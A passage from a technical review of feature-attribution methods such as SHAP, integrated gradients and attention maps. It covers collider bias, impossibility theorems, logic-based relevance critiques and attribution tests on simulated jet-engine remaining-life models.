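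*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes a stricter requirement, the statistical association property. A method with this property gives an input a non-zero score only when the input is statistically associated with the target. According to the paper, people rely on this property whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge or to look for new causes of disease. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age could then wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older patients.

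The property is too strict for an engineer who wants to know which sensor failures would disable the detector. But the paper is right that simple models can have this problem too, since the detector has it with only two weights, both visible. The paper's warning also applies to additive models like the pneumonia model, whose curves can include suppressors.

### Collider bias

The conditional score of −0.25 has a different origin. Floor vibration and the fault are unrelated across all the records, but they are strongly related among records where the bearing sensor reads 5, because there the two must add up to 5. Someone who knows only the bearing reading will estimate the fault at 2.5. Learning that the floor vibration is 3 lowers the estimate to 2, since the floor accounts for more of the reading than expected. The conditional score is half of this 0.5 drop, with a negative sign because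 the estimate fell.

In a causal diagram, the bearing reading is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, here from the fault and from the floor. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value creates an association between its causes, called collider bias. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

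They give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simulation, diabetes raises the glucose reading by 40, and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. The size of the breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. But a big breakfast explains a high reading, so the Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective.

A reader would probably spot that mistake. A second simulation is more worrying. In it, a high body mass index increased the risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values indicated a lower risk. The model also included two measures of blood sugar, both colliders, and they introduced enough bias to reverse the sign of the attribution to body mass index.

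Scoring each input on its own avoids collider bias but misses inputs that are informative only in combination. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time at random. Neither valve's state alone helps predict a failure, but the two together predict every failure. Martin and Haufe make the same argument with the product of two random bits. Their example doesn't quite work, because the product can be 1 only if both bits are 1, so each bit is informative by itself.

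### The dispute over missing inputs

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws but approximated them with independent draws, because conditional draws are difficult to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) set out to improve this approximation in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, and warned that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

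Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. The numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations in the factory. One can find the effect of one number by setting it and drawing the others from their usual distribution, independently of the value set.

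The simplest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, that are always equal, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Interventional values give the whole 0.5 to the first input, while conditional values give each input 0.25. For someone debugging the model, the 0.25 given to the second input is an error, because the model never uses that input.

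Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models. They took the correct answer to be each weight multiplied by the input's distance from its mean, and interventional values came closer to it. For a linear model, that product is the interventional value, so the experiments are a useful check on the software but don't show which definition is better.

The argument for conditional values is that when inputs are strongly related, drawing them independently can produce unrealistic combinations. For example, it can pair a bearing reading of 5 with a floor reading of −2, which would mean a fault signal of 7, seven standard deviations above average. Subtracting the floor reading from the bearing reading still gives the correct result for that pair, but a neural network could output anything, because its training data contained no such pairs.

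*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured how often Shapley explanations were wrong on simulated data resembling readings from redundant sensors. Each record had 20 noisy readings of the same hidden state, but in 1% of records the first five readings reflected the opposite state. A model detected these faulty records perfectly. The paper counted an explanation as wrong unless those five readings had the five highest scores.

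With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional draws produced far fewer errors. Independent draws mix readings from different records, which breaks the agreement between them, so the calculation itself creates faulty records. This is strong evidence against using interventional values uncritically for redundant sensors, even when the aim is only to explain the model.

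Frye and colleagues also show that if a model predicts as well as possible, the conditional value of a group of inputs depends only on how well that group predicts the target. The floor reading alone does not help predict the fault, so its value by itself in the table is zero. Its attribution is still −0.25 because it helps predict the fault once the bearing reading is known.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the purpose. In one test, they imagined loan applicants who wanted to lower the default risk that a bank's model predicted for them. Setting inputs to their averages in the order given by interventional values lowered the predicted risk much faster than using the conditional order. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear, and in a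 linear model interventional values measure exactly how much the prediction changes when an input is set to its average.

In the other test, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values found more of the 40. Those genes caused the response, whereas sensors mostly record the effects of a fault. Colliders such as the bearing reading are therefore much more likely in sensor data, so the result may not carry over.

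Conditional values also require an estimate of how every group of inputs varies with every other, which is hard to get for hundreds of signals. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both versions. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper reporting Shapley values name the version it computed. They consider interventional values suitable for causal reasoning if the inputs can be changed independently. The inputs in the factory can't be, because shaking the floor also shakes the bearing sensor.

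### Adding a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, take account of such links between inputs. They keep Shapley's formula but define the value of a group of inputs as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* means that someone intervenes in the real world to set the inputs in *S* to their values and lets the effects reach the other inputs. Working out those effects requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which.

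For the fault detector, the answer depends on what it means to set the floor reading to 3. If it means tampering with the sensor, the bearing reading is unaffected, and the scores are +5 and −3 as before. If it means making the floor vibrate at 3, the bearing reading also rises by 3 on average, so with only the floor set the output averages 0. With only the bearing reading set to 5, the floor stays at its average and the output is 5. The scores are then

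$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(5-0)+(2-0)\bigr]=3.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(2-5)\bigr]=-1.5$$

The method can also split the −1.5 into a direct effect of −3, through the subtraction, and an indirect effect of +1.5, through the bearing reading. Recordings from the two sensors would look the same under either graph, so the engineer has to use knowledge of the factory to choose between the graphs.

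The method of Heskes and colleagues requires only a rough causal order of the inputs and a judgement about whether related inputs at the same level share a hidden cause or influence each other. They tested it on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., comparing a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13°C. Interventional Shapley values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13°C is cool for October but mild for December.

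Causal Shapley values still give the floor sensor a nonzero score, because they explain the detector's output. Measuring the effect of the same kind of intervention on the fault itself would give both sensors a score of zero, not just the floor sensor, because setting a sensor reading never changes the bearing.

Martin and Haufe's solution, cc-Shapley, scores an input by how much observing it improves the estimate of the fault while intervening on the other inputs. The floor reading scores 0 because it gives no information about the fault, either alone or when someone has set the bearing reading by hand. Observing a bearing reading of 5 raises the estimate from 0 to 2.5 on its own, and from 0 to 2 if someone has set the floor vibrating at 3. The bearing sensor's score is the average of these two increases, 2.25.

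Martin and Haufe accept that the scores no longer add up to the prediction in order to remove collider bias. Their method also needs a complete causal graph with no hidden common causes, and calculating the scores requires fitting many models. The method as it stands is unsuitable for images, because a given pixel can show different things in different pictures.

| Version | Bearing | Floor | What the score measures | What it assumes or needs |
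|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +5 | −3 | Effect of a number on the program's output | Sensible outputs for unusual combinations of inputs |
| Conditional | +2.25 | −0.25 | Effect of learning a reading on the expected output | An estimate of how the inputs vary together |
| Causal, tampering with the floor sensor | +5 | −3 | Effect on the output of setting a reading | At least a partial causal graph |
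| Causal, shaking the floor | +3.5 | −1.5 | Effect on the output of setting a reading, including its effect on other readings | At least a partial causal graph |
| cc-Shapley, shaking the floor | +2.25 | 0 | What a reading reveals about the fault when the others are set | A complete causal graph |

### Mild correlations among many inputs

Real models have many partly related inputs, and even weak relationships can lead to misleading attributions. In a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino (*Explainability in machine learning*) simulated data with 50 inputs and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus noise. They fitted four types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the rankings with the true weights. They repeated the exercise 500 times.

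The rankings were almost perfect when the inputs were independent, but when the inputs were correlated, with a median correlation of only about 0.2, the typical rank agreement for the top ten inputs fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. In many of these runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, but a model trained on correlated inputs may have learned different weights. A ranking that disagrees with the generating weights could therefore still describe the model correctly, so their results don't quite support their conclusion that the explanations hide what drives the model. Either way, an engineer can't rely on the ranking to learn about the machine.

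They consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP largely impractical for routine use, and suggest scoring groups of related inputs instead. In the fault detector, the two sensors score 2 as a group with either kind of draw. The group score avoids implying that the floor affects the fault, but it also hides the detector's dependence on the floor sensor.

They also suggest testing how the output responds to realistic changes in the inputs. If both of the detector's readings rise by 1, as they would when the floor shakes, the output does not change. If only the bearing reading rises by 1, as it would when a fault grows, the output rises by 1. These two tests describe the detector better than any pair of scores in the table, but only someone who knows that floor vibration reaches both sensors would think of running them.

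## Proofs that an attribution can misdescribe the model

An attribution can mislead even when the model has only one sensor and the question isn't about causes. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 when an engine's temperature is above 80 degrees and 0 otherwise. The temperature is above 80 in 10% of the baseline readings, so the average output is 0.1. At 95 degrees the alarm outputs 1, and the attribution to temperature is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The output is still 1 at 85 degrees, though an engineer might take the high score to mean that a small change in temperature would change it.

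A second model outputs T/100, where T is the temperature, and the baseline temperatures average 50 degrees. At 50 degrees, the model's output equals its average output, so the attribution to temperature is 0, even though each degree of warming or cooling changes the output by 0.01.

Both scores are correct. Temperature is the only input, so SHAP assigns it the whole difference between the output and its baseline average. That difference, 0.9, is how much the alarm's output falls, on average, when random baseline readings replace the reading of 95. Using it to predict the effect of a change of a few degrees is a mistake.

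### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values and integrated gradients scores can misdescribe models of any reasonably flexible type, including most neural networks. If users have only these scores to tell whether raising an input slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, no rule for reading them is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

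Temperature can get the same score in two monitors even when a rise in temperature would move their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose the baseline readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 degrees. Monitor A's output rises steadily from 0 at 0 degrees to 0.6 at 60 degrees, then falls steadily to 0 at 100 degrees. Monitor B's output follows the same pattern but peaks at 40 degrees. Both outputs average 0.3. At 50 degrees both monitors output 0.5, so temperature scores 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 in each. But one more degree raises A's output by 0.01 and lowers B's by 0.01.

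Models that behave identically near a reading can also get different scores. Monitor A matches the T/100 model at every temperature up to 60 degrees, yet at 50 degrees temperature scores 0.2 in one and 0 in the other, because the two models differ above 60. The general proof uses the same method. It keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the current reading and changes the output elsewhere so that the average produces any chosen score.

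The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one. Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem does not show whether it can misdescribe a model.

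Some baseline values must lie more than a distance δ from the input's current value. For any behaviour the user wants to detect within that distance, the class of models must include ones that behave that way there and follow straight lines farther out. Modestly sized networks built from ReLUs, a standard component whose output is made of straight pieces, can do this.

Now let the user choose between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", by any rule that looks only at the attributions. Call the rule's specificity its lowest probability of being right among all the models that rise, and its sensitivity the lowest probability among all those that fall. Then

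$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so a user can reach the limit without looking at the attributions. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, including "changes" and "does not change", which matters when checking whether an X-ray classifier depends on a watermark. The plain gradient does answer this question reliably for small enough changes, because it depends only on the model's behaviour close to the input.

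### Experiments, and asking the model directly

A theorem about every possible model might not matter for the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of small images. For 20 test cases per data set, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. From the outputs, they determined whether raising the input gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. They then tried to predict both answers from the attributions.

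SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are less damaging than they sound because the researchers tested single pixels, while a radiologist wants to know about a whole marker or a patch of lung. A heat map that is useless for single pixels could still pick out a marker.

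Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and test it by running the model on suitable inputs. To find out whether the alarm would stop if the engine were 10 degrees cooler, an engineer can lower the temperature input from 95 to 85, run the model once and check the output, without computing an attribution.

Some questions need far more model runs to answer. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and a tester wants to know whether any combination of small increases, up to 5% in each pixel, can raise the output by 1%. The tester tries random combinations and reports a dependence if any of them raises the output. This method never gives a false alarm. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change by more than the largest change in any pixel, about 20,000 runs will detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time.

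That figure is too low for some models, because the calculation assumes that the combination with the largest effect has other revealing combinations on all sides. If the output is highest when all ten pixels are at their brightest, each pixel can only get darker from there. The revealing region can then be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times smaller, and the test may need about 22 million runs. A tester who suspects this pattern can brighten all ten pixels together, but the number of runs needed for a guarantee that covers every combination rises quickly with the number of pixels.

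### Inputs that matter but score zero

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem is for continuous inputs, so it does not strictly cover this case, in which a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva found that the inference can also fail for inputs with only two values.

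They start from a logical definition of what matters to a prediction. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever the other inputs are. In symbols, a set *S* is sufficient for the output at *v* if

$$\forall x:\ x_S=v_S\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v)$$

An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that an input is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that can be changed to alter the prediction. Altering the prediction therefore never requires changing an irrelevant input.

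Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a decision tree with two inputs, which we can think of as switches. Its outputs are:

| | Switch 2 on | Switch 2 off |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 on | 1 | 1 |
| Switch 1 off | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose both switches are on, so the output is 1. Switch 1 is relevant because leaving it on guarantees an output of 1 and turning it off changes the output. Switch 2 is irrelevant because it has no effect while switch 1 is on.

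For SHAP, let all four combinations be equally likely. The average output is 0.75. It is 1 if we know only that switch 1 is on, and 1.25 if we know only that switch 2 is on. The SHAP values are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.75)+(1-1.25)\bigr]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(1.25-0.75)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.25$$

Switch 1 is the only switch that matters for this output, but it scores zero because its two contributions, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel out. All of the attribution goes to switch 2, because of the effect it would have if switch 1 were off.

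The ranking can also depend on cases that have little to do with the one being explained. In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), Marques-Silva and Huang describe a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student will take up. It always predicts one activity for honours students. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the SHAP values are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the urban home and −0.5 for the subject. Suppose the tree's predictions for arts students without honours drop from 4 to 2 for those from outside cities and from 7 to 3 for those from cities. The predictions for honours students stay the same, but the science student's honours status rises from last place to first, with a SHAP value of 0.28.

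Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs. For more than 99% of these functions, SHAP gave an irrelevant input a nonzero score in at least one case. An irrelevant input had the highest score for only 1.9% of the functions. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond switches and trees to continuous models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

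Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that SHAP and relevance simply measure different things. They reply that an input should have no importance if it plays no part in guaranteeing or changing the prediction. They are right if "important" means that changing the input could change this output. But SHAP is defined only to divide up the difference between the output and the average output, and it does that correctly in the two-switch tree. The tree shows only that the common reading of a zero score, "this input made no difference here", is wrong.

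### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but redefine the value of a set of inputs, so that an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The value is now 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the two-switch tree, switch 1 alone is sufficient and switch 2 alone is not, so their scores are 1 and 0.

A simpler repair would keep SHAP's averages but explain only whether the output stays the same. This happens to work for the two-switch tree, but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) points out that it turns the model into a yes-or-no classifier, which can have the same problems as any other classifier.

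The corrected scores lose information that engineers may want. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a temperature reading raised or lowered the predicted risk. They also always add up to 1, whether the risk is 24% or 90%. For a numerical output, someone also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

They are also hard to compute for complex models. Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, deals with this by checking sufficiency only within a sample of inputs, which may be the training data. The results can be badly wrong for sensors that record many decimal places. If a temperature of 71.38 degrees occurs in no other record, the sample cannot contain another record with the same temperature but a different output, so temperature alone counts as sufficient even if the model ignores it.

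Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs chosen by nuSHAP and SHAP, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. When they ranked SHAP values by size, the average agreement was 0.84 and 0.69 for decision trees on two data sets, and 0.00 for a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that the tools are essentially uncorrelated, but this is untrue of the decision trees. Where the tools disagree, the comparison can't show which is more useful.

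### Do the proofs apply to trained networks?

The most obvious objection to all these results is that they concern worst cases, which may never arise in a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues require a rule to work for every model in the class, and Huang and Marques-Silva chose the numbers in their trees to produce the failure.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this with a result about averages. They consider curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 with the sign of the slope there. The signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time for a range of baselines. The main theorem does not cover curves this simple, so a model's flexibility is not the only source of errors. This result and the experiments on trained networks make the theorem hard to dismiss as a curiosity, although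 none of the evidence measures how often a heat map picks out the wrong region.

Another reply is that users often know more about a model than the theorem assumes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies how much users need to know. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. This is a very weak requirement, and they stress that meeting it does not make an explanation useful.

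SHAP fails even this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. It also fails for additive models like the pneumonia model if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because a SHAP value fixes the height of a curve at one point and the curve can take any shape on either side. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. But SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a maximum depth for the tree, and gradients do if the user knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

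One could also drop a property the theorem depends on. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive and builds attributions from simple functions that, like the temperature alarm, jump between two values. Without completeness, the theorem no longer applies, but that does not by itself show that users can answer their question with the new scores.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) studies the common practice of dropping inputs whose SHAP values are small on average. This practice can fail when sensors are related. Suppose two sensors always agree, and each reads 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A model outputs 0 when both read 0, 1 whenever the first reads 1, and 2 when only the second reads 1. The first sensor's interventional SHAP value is zero on every real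 record, but if that sensor breaks and reads 0 while the second reads 1, the output changes from 1 to 2.

The remedy is to shuffle each sensor's readings separately among the records before computing the scores. The shuffled data include cases where the sensors disagree, and the average size of the first sensor's score rises from 0 to 0.25. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if an input's average score on such shuffled data is small, removing the input has little effect on the model's predictions on those data. The effect could still be large in rare cases.

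These exceptions are of limited help with the deep networks that read X-rays or camera frames. A network has no equivalent of a tree's depth that would make its SHAP values informative in the same way. Knowing a limit on how fast the network's output can change is not enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still holds under such a limit. A limit on how fast the gradient changes would make gradients informative, but the user would have to know that limit for the specific network. Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tabular data and leave images to later work, but they note that networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs often have gradients that people find easier to interpret.

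An auditor can still get good guesses from a heat map despite the theorem, but for an ordinary image network the auditor has to test them, as the COVID-19 auditors did by swapping the laterality markers.

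## Remaining-life prediction for aircraft engines

Airlines want to know how many more flights an engine can make before it fails, which is called its remaining useful life. Researchers usually use simulated engines to test models that predict this number. Records of real machines seldom follow a fault all the way to failure, as Ramasso and Saxena explain in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*.

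The most popular simulated data come from C-MAPSS, NASA's model of a large turbofan. In each simulated engine, one or more parts lose efficiency and airflow at an accelerating rate. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues count an engine as failed when any of several operating margins reaches zero. The simplest subset, FD001, has 100 engines for training and 100 for testing. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* lists the same single fault for all 200, a deteriorating high-pressure compressor. For every flight, or cycle, the files give three operating settings and 21 sensor readings, mostly temperatures, pressures and speeds.

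Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used these data in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* to test whether heat maps of such models are reliable. They dropped the sensors whose readings never change and rescaled the others to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training engines. Their networks take the last 30 cycles as input, in a grid with one cell for each sensor in each cycle, and a heat map gives every cell a score.

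The readings of a fairly new engine hardly show whether it has 180 or 250 cycles (flights) left. The researchers therefore followed the usual convention of treating every remaining life above 125 cycles as 125. They scored errors with a formula from a 2008 competition. The penalty is $e^{n/13}-1$ points for a predicted life that is *n* cycles too short and $e^{n/10}-1$ for one that is *n* cycles too long. Predicting failure 30 cycles too early adds 9.1 points, and predicting it 30 cycles too late adds 19.1. Late predictions receive a larger penalty because they could leave a failing engine in service.

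### Deletion, noise and retraining

The most accurate of the three networks was an LSTM, which reads the cycles in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Its root-mean-square error on FD001 was 15.5 cycles. A small Transformer, which compares all the cycles in the window with one another, had an error of 16.1, and a convolutional network had an error of 18.7. Published convolutional networks often have errors of 12 to 16 cycles, so these are ordinary models, as the researchers intended.

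They applied integrated gradients and occlusion to the LSTM. For the Transformer, they used its attention weights, which determine how much information the last cycle takes from each of the others. Attention gives one weight per cycle, so they assigned the same weight to every sensor in that cycle.

The researchers ran deletion and insertion tests, using zero as the blank value. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the inputs and redrew the maps. They then trained a second LSTM from a different random seed and compared its maps with those of the first.

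| Test on 40 FD001 engines | Integrated gradients (LSTM) | Occlusion (LSTM) | Attention (Transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% of cells | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Distance from the original prediction with only the top 20% restored | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Rank correlation of maps with and without noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
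| Rank correlation of maps from two seeds | 0.63 | 0.56 | Not measured |

The noise test changes the input slightly while holding the network fixed. A network whose output varies smoothly will pass almost automatically, and so will a map that has nothing to do with the network. For example, if a program always coloured the last five cycles, its map would not change at all. Attention scored as well as the other two methods on this test, despite doing much worse on deletion.

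Retraining a network can change its attributions even when the input and the prediction stay the same. Suppose wear raises two temperature readings together, so they are nearly always equal. One LSTM learns to subtract 10 cycles of life for each unit of the first reading, and another learns to subtract 10 for each unit of the second. For an engine with both readings 2 units above average, both networks predict 20 cycles less than the average. Integrated gradients gives the two sensors −20 and 0 in the first network, and 0 and −20 in the second. Noise might change a reading from 2 to 2.05 and a score from −20 to −20.5, but it would not change which sensor has the larger attribution.

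Both maps in this example are faithful to their own networks, but they disagree. An engineer who treats the top sensor as a clue to the fault would therefore look in a different place depending on the random numbers used to start training. The correlations of 0.63 and 0.56 suggest that something similar happens in practice, although they come from a single pair of networks. They are also calculated over every cell in the map, including the many unimportant ones, so they don't show how often the top sensor changed.

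### Problems with the comparison

The low deletion score for attention is hard to interpret because it comes from a different network, the Transformer, which may react less to missing data than the LSTM does. Attention also gives every sensor in a cycle the same score, so deleting its top 20% of cells removes six complete cycles. Wear develops slowly, and the other 24 cycles probably contain much the same information. Integrated gradients scores each sensor separately, so deletion can remove the most influential sensors from every cycle. A fairer test would use the Transformer throughout, add up the integrated gradients scores within each cycle, and delete six cycles chosen by each method and six chosen at random. Nguyen and colleagues give no results for random deletion, so it is unclear how much of the 36-cycle change comes from ranking the cells well.

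Replacing deleted readings with zero also favours integrated gradients and occlusion. Zero is the sensor's average over all the training engines, new and worn, so deleting a high temperature makes a worn engine look healthier. Both methods measure the effect of moving readings to this same average, while attention has no baseline. Some engines fly in six different conditions, and if the researchers averaged each sensor over all six, as their description suggests, the average may match none of them. In the two subsets with six conditions, deletion moved the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles for occlusion and by 42 and 35 for integrated gradients, but some of that movement may be the network's reaction to combinations of readings that no real flight would produce.

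Deleting many cells at once can also hide important ones. If one cell adds 20 cycles to the prediction and another subtracts 20, a perfect ranking puts both at the top, but deleting them together changes nothing. A worse ranking that picks two cells worth +5 each then looks better. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) shows that this affects real comparisons. The paper used integrated gradients to rank the inputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, then removed the top 10%. Ranking by absolute score left 97.4% of the predicted classes unchanged, while putting the most positive scores first left only 85.5% unchanged, which made the second ranking look better.

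They then removed the inputs one at a time and added up the absolute changes. By this measure, ranking by size did better, scoring 0.342 against 0.248. They acknowledge that someone could inflate the new measure by deliberately alternating positive and negative inputs. Nguyen and colleagues ranked cells by size and deleted them together, so their figures may understate how well integrated gradients and occlusion found the influential cells.

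They did not test SHAP because they said calculating a value for every cell would take too long. They could have treated all 30 readings from a sensor as one input, much as the team behind the operating-theatre system Prescience calculated one value per signal. Engineers would then have had one score per sensor, which is easier to use than hundreds of scores for cells.

Their warning against using attention to identify a sensor is still sound even without an experiment, because a method that gives every sensor the same score can't single one out. The warning is relevant to recent work. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) also used FD001 and weighted time steps by attention, and it describes the resulting maps as "directly actionable by maintenance engineers".

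### What to file with a maintenance report

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that a maintenance report include the model's accuracy on the standard test engines, a deletion curve for the attribution method, and the agreement between seeds. They write that the heat map is not a diagnosis if deleting 20% of the cells barely changes the prediction.

This would be a clear improvement on a heat map alone. The deletion curve needs a random-deletion curve from the same network for comparison. The agreement between seeds would be more useful as a list of the sensors that stay in the top five across, say, ten training runs. An engineer could then see whether the sensor named in the report is a stable choice.

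All three items describe the model's general behaviour, but the engineer has to decide about one engine. Adding a test on that engine's own record would help. For example, the analyst could replace its exhaust temperatures with those of a healthier engine flown in the same conditions and report that the predicted life rises from 20 cycles to 45. Even a map that passes every test does not diagnose the engine, because none of the tests measures the condition of any part.

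### A ranking of SHAP and Grad-CAM for fall detection

Deletion tests are also popular for other kinds of time series. In *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026) trained an LSTM to tell falls from sitting, standing and picking things up, using the positions of 25 body joints over 100 frames of video. It was right 94.3% of the time. In their deletion test, where a higher score means a faster drop in the model's confidence, SHAP scored 0.89 and Grad-CAM 0.82. Their own method, T-SHAP, which averages each SHAP value with its neighbours in time, scored 0.91.

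SHAP's advantage over Grad-CAM may come from the choice of network. Grad-CAM needs feature maps, which an LSTM doesn't have in the usual form, and one passage in the study reports applying it to a separate convolutional network. Another passage describes all the methods as explaining identical predictions. If the first passage is right, Grad-CAM should be compared with SHAP on a convolutional network, which scored 0.80, and Grad-CAM would be slightly ahead.

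The benefit of smoothing is also doubtful. Averaging over three frames scored 0.85, which is worse than no averaging, while five frames scored 0.91 and seven scored 0.93. Smoothing also assigns importance to frames that had none. If one frame has a SHAP value of 10 and its neighbours have 0, averaging over five frames gives all five a score of 2. Deletion then tends to remove continuous stretches of movement, which may disturb the model more than scattered gaps do, even if the individual scores are less accurate.

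Saleh and Tabatabaei suggest that a care worker could use the scores to tell whether a risk comes from "lower-limb weakness" or poor posture. But the model learned to recognise falls, and knees move in a characteristic way during a fall whatever caused it. A high score for the knees may reflect how the model distinguishes falling from sitting, so it doesn't show that weak legs caused the fall.

### Can one score per reading explain a time series?

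A more basic objection is that scoring each reading separately ignores the connections between moments in time. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues this with models that have only two time steps. Suppose wear carries over from one flight to the next, so yesterday's temperature $x_1$ helps predict today's, $x_2$. Compare these models:

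$$f_A=2x_2,\qquad f_B=2x_2+x_1,\qquad f_C=2x_2+(x_2-x_1)$$

Yesterday's reading, $x_1$, affects model A's output only through its influence on today's reading, while model B also uses $x_1$ directly. According to the paper, a good explanation should give $x_1$ a score of zero in A but not in B.

The standard methods did this in the paper's own experiments with models of this form. Kernel SHAP gave $x_1$ average scores of 0.00 and 0.42, and integrated gradients gave 0.00 and 0.40. These results conflict with the paper's proof sketch, in which both the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP credit $x_1$ in model A, but only the conditional version credits an input that the formula ignores.

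Model C is harder to judge. If the two temperatures are always equal, the bracket is always zero and C gives the same output as A on every real record. Kernel SHAP and the gradient methods still gave $x_1$ a score, which the paper counts as an error. The score is an error for someone who wants to know what the model does on normal flights, but an engineer planning for broken sensors needs it, because a fault that corrupts yesterday's reading will change C's output and not A's. This is the same dispute as the earlier one over missing inputs, and time series don't resolve it.

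Three methods designed for time series avoided the error in C, but in B, where the model does use $x_1$, two of them also gave it a score of zero and the third gave it only 0.01.

The paper proposes replacing the usual scores with a larger table that has an entry for every combination of input variable, forecast variable and time step. For a model that forecasts many variables, this would show which input affects which forecast. A remaining-life model has only one output, so its table would have the same shape as an ordinary heat map. According to the abstract, the main fault is in how existing methods calculate their scores, not in their use of single numbers. The paper has no working method for filling in the table.

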